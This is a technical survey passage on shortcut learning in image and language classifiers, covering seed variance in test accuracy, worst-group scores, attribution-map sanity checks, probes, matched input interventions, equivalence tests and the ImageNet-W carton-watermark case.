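Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimated how much of the spread in accuracy between training runs is real. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and split the 10,000 test pictures into halves. The quarter of the models that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their good scores were almost entirely luck.

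This suggests a formula. Let $n$ be the number of test examples, $V$ the variance of the models' test-set error rates, and $v_i$ the variance of their errors on example $i$, where an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of the error rate should be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i$. Any excess reflects real differences between models:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i\right)$$

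For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would produce 0.145. The real standard deviation is therefore about $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.03$ points.

Jordan then applied the formula to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses drawings instead of photographs. So properly trained networks of one kind are almost equal in held-out accuracy and differ more on some other data, though 0.257 points is still small. Large differences like those on HANS seem to require a test that targets a cue for which the training data don't determine the model's behaviour.

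### Equal scores after different training

A developer may also compare models that learned from different data, each with its own held-out score. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how little such a comparison can reveal. They overlaid one of ten textures on each CIFAR-10 image and varied the probability $p$ that the texture matched the object's class. The object is the intended cue, and the texture is a planted shortcut.

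They turned the pictures into lists of numbers in seven ways, using six pretrained networks ("encoders") whose parameters stayed frozen and, for comparison, the raw pixels. On each kind of list they trained only a simple classifier, called a probe. In one condition they degraded the training pictures but kept the texture perfectly predictive. These are averages over the seven versions and three seeds:

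| Training condition | Accuracy on matched test | Accuracy on conflict cases | Conflict cases labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.10$ (chance) | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| $p = 0.50$ | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| $p = 0.75$ | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| $p = 1$, degraded | 0.836 | 0.056 | 0.773 |
| $p = 1$ | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 |

Averaged across encoders, the probes trained at $p = 0.50$ and those trained on degraded pictures had nearly the same matched accuracy, 0.840 and 0.836. Their accuracies on conflict cases were 0.51 and 0.06, and the second is worse than guessing among ten classes. The gap also appears within a single encoder, ViT-B/16, where matched accuracies were 0.894 and 0.891 and conflict accuracies were 0.725 and 0.037.

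However, the scores of 0.840 and 0.836 come from different test sets, because the matched test, according to the paper, keeps each condition's training correlation between object and texture. The comparison therefore shows that models with nearly equal scores on different test sets can differ greatly in shortcut reliance, which is a weaker result than the seed experiments provide.

The reported accuracy is also inconsistent with that description of the test. If half the matched pictures at $p = 0.50$ had conflicting textures, and the probes were right on 50.8% of those, overall accuracy could not exceed 75.4%. The reported 84.0% implies that the matched test had fewer conflicting textures than the training data, or easier ones. This inconsistency doesn't affect the gap on the separate conflict test.

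Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, including the encoder. Networks that first learned from pictures with $p = 0.10$ did better on conflict cases than those that started with $p = 0.75$ (0.305 against 0.088). But after 48 further passes through data in which texture strongly predicted the class, networks from every condition labelled all conflict cases by texture. A strong enough shortcut in the training data can therefore remove differences between models by making all of them rely on it.

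### Has scale narrowed the spread?

Early comparisons of larger and smaller models showed no clear trend. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests with BiT, a bigger network than ResNet-50 that was pretrained on far more pictures. BiT's standard deviation was lower than ResNet-50's on pixelated photographs (0.8 points against 2.4) but higher on low-contrast ones (1.9 against 0.8). Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and estimated a real standard deviation in held-out accuracy of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model varied more because its fine-tuning was unstable.

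More recent work on language models finds that scale does make them more alike on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word. The larger models diverged for a period but became more similar again late in training, while the smaller ones never reconverged. Benchmark scores can also vary little between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points in average score, though by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation on a programming test was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models.

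None of these results settles whether larger models differ less in the cues they use, because models can agree on ordinary inputs and still differ on conflict cases. Two 2026 studies provide more relevant evidence.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model containing a 2-billion-parameter language model on recordings of audiobooks. Across six random seeds, its word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. To rule out sampling noise, the researchers enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. This reduced the sampling uncertainty in their main measure of inequality between accents by a factor of nine, but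 the spread between seeds hardly changed.

With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the corresponding ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points, but these come from only three seeds. Three random draws typically span about two-thirds of the range of six, so the second range would be about 5.7 points even if model size made no difference. The further drop to 2.66 could be due to scale or to chance, given so few runs. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings instead of 460 hours reduced the seed's effect on most measures of inequality between speakers but did not eliminate it.

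Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on artificial statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On questions that did mix them, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the networks' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band. The pretraining seed usually affected this accuracy much more than the fine-tuning seed did.

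They also tested ten public versions each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (160 million and 410 million parameters). After fine-tuning on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts to answer a new question. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. The larger model was generally more accurate, but its range was about twice as wide. This test is indirect evidence here because it measures whether a model can combine facts, not whether it relies on a shortcut.

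Scale has narrowed the differences between models on ordinary text and some benchmarks, but the evidence doesn't show a general narrowing on unusual inputs. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their result holds for much larger pretraining runs. Testing it on today's leading models would require pretraining each one several times, which is extremely expensive.

### When accuracy does predict behaviour elsewhere

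Models with higher held-out accuracy often perform better on other data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that this correlation was strong across many types of model, for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for satellite and wildlife photographs. It was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial corruptions and a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

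Miller and colleagues' result is compatible with the seed experiments because they compared models whose accuracies differed widely. D'Amour and colleagues found both patterns. BiT is about ten points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it scores 52.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 25.9% for ResNet-50. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, however, the rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. Held-out accuracy is useful for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but much less useful for choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy.

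Even small differences in held-out accuracy can partly predict performance on other tests. For the BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, held-out accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with accuracy on sentences containing spelling errors, but only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. Yang and Park found a correlation of 0.51 between accuracy on the familiar kind of question and accuracy on the mixed kind. Pretraining loss, however, was a poor way to pick the best networks. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised well.

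Shortcuts can break or reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on other data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on other data, and that shortcuts can have the same effect. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups reflected a strong spurious correlation. When the researchers instead divided pictures by class, without such a correlation, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

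## Why do subgroup scores, shifted test sets and explanations only partly close the gap?

Developers who don't trust average accuracy can also score rare kinds of input separately, test the model on data from elsewhere, map which parts of an input influenced the output, or look for traces of a cue inside the model. All four methods can reveal shortcuts, but they also miss some and can raise false alarms.

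### Subgroup scores

Calculating worst-group accuracy takes only a small table. Suppose a model gets these results on the Waterbirds test pictures:

| Group | Test pictures | Right | Accuracy | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 2,244 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 1,984 | 88.0% | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 642 | 610 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
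| Waterbird on land | 642 | 385 | 60.0% | 1.2% |

The worst-group accuracy is 60.0%, while the average, weighted by each group's share of the training pictures, is 97.6%.

Real networks behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in three ways. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Training with a strong penalty on large parameters gave 95.7% and 21.3%, and stopping training early gave 93.8% and 6.7%. The averages differ by less than four points, but the worst-group accuracies differ by up to 53. After standard training, the network also classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so subgroup scores are informative only on pictures the model hasn't seen.

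A low score for one group doesn't prove that the model relies on the shortcut, since birds might be hard to see in a forest. If so, landbirds in forests should also score badly, but in the table above they score highest. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to film reviews rewritten in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. When 90% of the positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English, worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for a classifier based on BERT and near zero for one based on GPT-2. A general weakness at Shakespearean English would have lowered accuracy for both Shakespearean groups.

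Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both classifiers, presumably measured on reviews in the training proportions. In the test they describe, style is random, so each group would contain about a quarter of the reviews. A classifier that fails on one group couldn't score above about 0.75 on that test.

Another way to separate difficulty from shortcut reliance is to train a second model on data without the correlation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does this with face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. If the first model's worst-group accuracy is much lower than the second's on the same balanced test, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

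All of this requires knowing the shortcut's value for each test example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are rarely available. It tested an automatic method for inferring them, SpRAy, and in the worst case only 20% of the labels in a minority group were right. If only a fifth of the pictures in a "waterbird on land" group belonged there, and the rest showed waterbirds on water, the model in the table would score 88% on that group instead of 60%.

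Approximate labels can still help in training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier, for which gender was the shortcut, by minimising the error on the worst group. When they replaced the gender labels with lipstick labels and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. However, someone still had to suspect a shortcut related to gender. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that group labels also miss subtle cues, such as particular pixels, that nobody would think to label.

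The test also needs enough conflict cases. A random held-out set of 1,000 Waterbirds pictures would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on 12 pictures has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With the 642 such pictures in the balanced test set, the standard error is about two points.

If the shortcut matches the label perfectly, two of the four groups are empty in any random split. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on a version of Waterbirds with this property gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 64.9% when the shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases. Measuring this required test pictures with the opposite pairings, which a developer with only the original data would not have.

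### Shifted test sets

A developer who can't label the shortcut can instead test the model on data from another source, such as another hospital or another style of picture, and hope the shortcut no longer works there. The test may expose a shortcut nobody has identified. But the new data usually differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy could come from blurrier pictures, harder examples or different labelling habits.

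Steady accuracy on new data is also ambiguous, because the data may contain the same shortcut. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025) found this with shortcuts that people can't easily see. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they searched for a small set of these patterns, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a network to recognise the class. They then removed all the other patterns from the pictures, and counted the class as subject to a frequency shortcut if the network still recognised more than a chosen share of its pictures. In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones.

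The shortcut classes generally scored higher than the others on the ordinary test. The same was true on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects. Both sets largely preserve texture, and most of the frequency shortcuts correspond to texture. But the shortcut classes scored lower than the others on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys. A developer who used only ImageNet-v2 and ImageNet-C as shifted sets would therefore have seen no sign of a problem.

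The classes being compared may differ in more than their frequency shortcuts. The filtering shows that a few wave patterns are enough for recognition, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses other information. Wang and colleagues report that one network, CCT, had many frequency shortcuts but used other information too.

A theorem in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* shows how the result can depend entirely on the choice of test set. In the paper's example, the intended cue matches the label 77.5% of the time in every dataset. The shortcut matches it 90% of the time in training, so training on enough data produces a model that follows the shortcut. The paper's formulas give these error rates:

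| Data | Shortcut matches label | Error of trained model | Error of a model that follows the intended cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 10% | 22.5% |
| First new dataset | 85% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Second new dataset | 35% | 65% | 22.5% |

The trained model is the same in every row. It beats the intended rule by 7.5 points on the first new dataset and does worse than guessing on the second. In general, following the shortcut is worse than following the intended cue only where the shortcut is less reliable than that cue.

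### Leaving out a whole dataset

When training data come from several sources, developers can create a shifted test by training on all but one source and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each source. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Fomin used 18 public datasets, merging two of them to leave 17 for the test. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could get every prompt in those 11 right just by recognising which dataset it came from.

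A classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with an ordinary random split, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The gap was similar or larger for three other language models. The loss in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points across the six datasets for which Fomin had an official test set for comparison.

Fomin's own check doesn't support blaming the gap on dataset-specific shortcuts. Of the 50 internal features with the most influence on one version of the classifier, 14 lost most of their influence when a particular dataset was left out, which suggests that they were shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin thinks that other features compensated, and doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

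Datasets built by similar methods may also share a shortcut, and leaving one out won't reveal it. Each round trains a new classifier, so the result describes a training procedure. The method doesn't test the model that a developer finally releases, which is trained on all the data.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Developers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The horse classifier of Lapuschkin and colleagues became famous because such maps highlighted the source tag.

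These maps can look convincing even when they have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks. In the first, parameter randomisation, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recalculated the map at each step. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. In the second, they compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

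Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed as the network's layers became random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using any model. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately.

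Later work has made the check itself look less decisive:

- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on specially designed pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.
- *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one common measure of similarity between maps, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.
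- *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests newer methods for image transformers, shows how much the measure matters. After full randomisation, one method's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, where 1 means identical up to scale. Yet the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 10.9%, and chance alone would give 10%.
- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects published results of both checks and has no entry for SHAP or LIME, two of the best-known attribution methods.

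A map that passes the check depends on the model somehow, but it may not reveal a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether maps can do so in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and others not to. To confirm the difference, they added the cue to pictures that lacked it. The prediction switched to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time in models trained to rely on it and less than 10% of the time in the others.

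They then compared each model's maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. For X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. For dog breeds, the gradient maps scored higher for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71). When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods detected it reliably.

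In an experiment from the same paper, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had been told, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user specifies in advance. Explanations may therefore help people confirm a shortcut they already suspect, but they did little to make people suspect one.

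In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Models trained on the first set used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. The researchers then used five attribution methods to make maps for all the models, on pictures with and without the watermark.

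Every method highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, regardless of the model's training data. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in the importance that the maps gave to that area, while the type of training data explained at most 3%. The methods included layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings that had highlighted the horse tag. That tag may well have influenced the horse classifier, but the highlighting is weak evidence that it did.

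A watermark may affect even a model that never saw one in training. The AUROC of such models fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the pictures where most of the dogs had watermarks. The models trained with watermarks on half the pictures of each animal are a better comparison, because their AUROC was about 0.89 on all three test sets and their maps still highlighted the watermark.

Some newer methods do better on planted shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) assigns importance to concepts instead of pixels, and its scores tracked models' growing reliance on a planted shortcut in two image collections (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82). Three versions of an older concept method did not track it reliably. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for unusual reliance on either the picture or the text in models that use both. It flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, without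 false alarms. But the test began with only 10 to 15 inputs per group. The method also edits inputs and checks whether the prediction changes, so its success is partly evidence for interventional tests.

### Reading a cue from inside a model

If a simple classifier (a probe) can tell from a network's internal activations whether a bird is on water, the network encodes the background but may not use it.

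Suppose the last layer of a network stores two numbers, $b$ for the bird and $s$ for the scenery. Each is 1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and the output is the sign of $b$. A probe can read the scenery from $s$ with perfect accuracy, but changing $s$ never changes the output. Real networks could easily contain unused information like this, especially if they were pretrained for many purposes.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to get from encoding to use by comparing two probes. One reads the task label and the other reads the shortcut. Each has a list of weights, $w_c$ for the label and $w_s$ for the shortcut, which defines a direction among the activations. Singh's measure, CDRE (correlation-dependent representational entanglement), is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

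$$\text{CDRE} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The idea is that a shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the task's direction.

Singh fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with three shortcuts. In the first, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was the word overlap in MNLI. Singh also tried a training penalty that discourages alignment between the two directions. These are the results when 99% of the training examples fitted the shortcut. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on reviews without the shortcut or, for MNLI, on pairs in which overlap doesn't predict the label. The gap is how much higher accuracy is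 when the shortcut always works.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy | Gap | Clean accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 30.2 points | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 37.4 points | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 14.0 points | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 11.5 points | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 15.0 points | 90.2% |
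| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 13.0 points | 91.3% |

CDRE was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma with capitals, but below 0.01 for both with the speaker prefix, even though a probe could read the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that alignment predicts harm, while being able to read a shortcut from the activations does not, and that the penalty helps where there is alignment to remove. The penalty helped by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it worked. That is a surprising coincidence across two models and two tasks, and a good reason to repeat the experiment.

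The first half of Singh's conclusion is sound, but the speaker prefix is a poor example of a harmless shortcut. Llama was right on 100% of the reviews with the prefix and 86% of those without it. It evidently used the prefix, despite a CDRE near zero. That gap is almost as large as the one for word overlap. In separate runs, Llama's gap was 30 points for the prefix and 15 for word overlap, although their CDRE values were similar.

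The two-number network shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is now the sign of $b + 2s$, so it always follows the scenery. On pictures where birds and scenery are unrelated, the probe for the bird still uses only $b$ and the probe for the scenery still uses only $s$. Their directions are at right angles and CDRE is 0, as it was when the network ignored the scenery. Neither probe depends on the weights that produce the output, but changing $s$ while holding $b$ fixed would distinguish the two networks.

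## How does a matched intervention on a frozen model work?

Researchers can run the same kind of test by changing a network's input instead of its internal numbers. To find out whether the horse classifier relies on the source tag, a tester covers the tag and records how much the score for "horse" changes. Covering any part of a picture might lower the score, so the tester compares this change with the change from covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the same picture.

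### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. Besides its parameters, this means fixing everything else that affects the output, such as how the software resizes pictures and how high a score must be to count as "horse".
2. Choose the audit set, which is the set of inputs for the test. The model must not have trained on them, and they must contain the part that the tester wants to change. Here, they are new pictures with a source tag.
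3. Choose the part to change and the operator, which is the rule for changing it. Here, the operator fills the tag's area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
4. Record the model's output for each picture before and after the change.
5. Repeat the change as a matched control, with the same operator and the same number of pixels but in a different place. Averaging over several places makes the result depend less on any one of them.
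6. Within each picture, subtract the effect of the control from the effect of covering the tag.
7. Average these differences over the audit set and calculate the uncertainty in the average.

*ISAAC* describes the procedure in a form that also works for text, proteins or tables of data. An input is a list of components, such as words or amino acids, and the tester applies the operator to only some of them. *ISAAC* chooses these using a structural prior, which is outside knowledge of which components ought to matter for the task. The main edit changes components that ought to matter, and the control changes the same number of other components. The horse test uses the same calculation, but its main edit changes a part that ought not to matter.

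Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, and $I(x)$ for the input after the intervention $I$. The response difference is

$$\delta(x, I) = f(I(x)) - f(x)$$

The flip rate is the share of audited inputs whose predicted label changes. With $N$ inputs and predicted labels $\hat{y}$, it is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(I(x_i)) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

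where the bracket counts as 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the horse classifier outputs "horse" when its score exceeds 0.5, and five pictures give these results:

| Picture | Original score | Tag covered | Control patch covered | $\delta$ for tag | $\delta$ for control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.55 | −0.02 | −0.53 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | −0.35 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
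| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.20 | +0.01 | −0.21 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| E | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.29 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

Covering the tag lowers the score by 0.26 more, on average, than covering the control patch. It also flips three of the five labels (60%), compared with 20% for the control.

The flip rate is easy to understand and can be compared across models whose scores use different scales. But it depends on how close the scores are to the threshold. Picture C's score fell by 0.20 without a flip, while picture D started so near the threshold that even the control patch flipped it. The toy model that added up points for bird and background is an extreme case, because swapping the background changes its score but gives a flip rate of zero.

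Response differences also have a weakness, because increases and decreases can cancel out. *ISAAC* makes several edits to each input and takes the median of the signed responses, so edits that move the score strongly but in inconsistent directions count for little. It then combines the main and control medians into a ratio called the Reasoning Score. Averaging the absolute sizes of the responses instead would measure sensitivity regardless of direction.

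### What the fixed elements rule out

Keeping the parameters fixed rules out the effects of retraining, which can change a model's behaviour even when only the random seed differs. Editing a single picture also avoids differences between examples, because covering the tag leaves the horse and the rest of the picture unchanged.

Using the same operator on the same number of pixels helps to rule out general damage. Any grey patch hides part of the picture, and it may also affect the model because the training pictures contained no such patches. In picture D, the control patch lowered the score by 0.12, so the tag doesn't account for the whole drop of 0.30. But subtracting the control's drop assumes that the general damage is equal in both places. If the tag sits on plain sky and the control patch covers a horse's leg, the control will do more damage and the tester will underestimate the tag's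 effect.

### When models need equal accuracy

If covering the tag changes a classifier's output much more than covering other patches does, the classifier relies on the tag, whether its accuracy is 70% or 99%. A claim about one model therefore doesn't require comparing accuracies.

Accuracy matters when a tester compares models. Suppose covering the tag flips 40% of one model's labels and 10% of another's. The second model might rely less on the tag, or it might be a poor model that rarely outputs "horse" and so has few such labels that could flip. The second explanation is less likely if the models are equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues checked for equal accuracy on held-out data, but models compared by intervention should be equally accurate on the audit set, which may be an unusual subset of the data.

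A non-significant difference in accuracy does not establish this. It can mean that the difference is tiny or that the data are too few or too variable to detect a large one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains this problem and recommends an equivalence test, in which the tester first chooses a margin, such as three percentage points, below which a difference is too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of +3 points or more, and another checks whether they rule out −3 points or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

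When two models classify the same $n$ inputs, the calculation uses the $b$ inputs that only the first gets right and the $c$ inputs that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

| Audited inputs | Only first model right | Only second model right | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
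| 200 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 point | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 1.0 point | −0.7 to 2.7 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger audit set shows equivalence within three points. Neither would show it within two.

Choosing the margin requires judging the consequences of a difference that size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect of interest. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of digestive-tract images, uses three points because a doctor will review the classifiers' outputs. In an audit, a sensible margin would be a gap in accuracy too small to explain the difference in responses.

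Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many inputs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of a language model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, but on 17.66% of the problems only one of them was right. Singh calculates that an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems, even if the true difference were zero. This number is too low, because both one-sided tests have to succeed, which would happen only about 60% of the time with 2,730 problems. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a formula that corrects for this, and the same correction here gives about 3,780 problems.

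*ISAAC* compares three models of drug binding with AUROCs of 0.876, 0.882 and 0.907 on the audit set. It describes their performance as nearly indistinguishable but reports no equivalence test, and the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest AUROCs do not overlap. *ISAAC* also argues that accuracy can't explain its results because the model with the highest AUROC did not respond most strongly to edits at the binding site. This argument is better, but three models are too few to show that accuracy has no influence on the responses.

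### Removing, adding and swapping cues

A tester can remove a cue by covering the tag, or add one by putting the tag on, for instance, a picture of a car. If adding the tag raises the score for "horse", the tag can influence the classifier even when there is no horse. Covering the tag may have no effect because another cue supports the same label, and adding it may have no effect because a real car is strong evidence against "horse".

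Swapping replaces one value of a cue with another, for example by putting a forest in the background instead of a lake. The picture stays complete, but cutting and pasting may leave visible edges. To control for this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, use a benchmark that compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have pasted edges, so the edges alone can't explain a difference. A ResNet-50 was 5.2 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds.

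A tester can use additions or swaps to create conflict cases and see which cue the label follows. This reveals the stronger cue but can miss a weaker one. For example, the toy model of bird and background always follows the bird, so conflict cases would miss any weaker reliance on the background.

### A watermark and the "carton" class

Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has one. To test whether models rely on the watermark, they created ImageNet-W by adding the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in translucent text, to every validation picture.

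ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. This drop alone doesn't show that the model had learned anything about watermarks, because text across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object.

Adding the watermark raised the average probability that the model gave to "carton" by 7.56 percentage points, from 0.07%. Accuracy on real carton pictures rose from 48% to 88%. If the watermark had only hidden parts of the images, cartons should have become harder to recognise too, so the model evidently treated it as a sign of a carton.

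However, the average probability of "carton" was still below 8%, so other effects of the text probably contributed to the 26.7-point drop. Li and colleagues' tests of other texts on the same network support this:

| Added text | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, Chinese | −26.6 points | +40 points |
| "Shortcut" twice, Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
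| "Shortcut", Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |
| "Shortcut", English | −6.4 | +8 |
| "One two three four five six", Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| First 12 letters of the alphabet | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut", Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |

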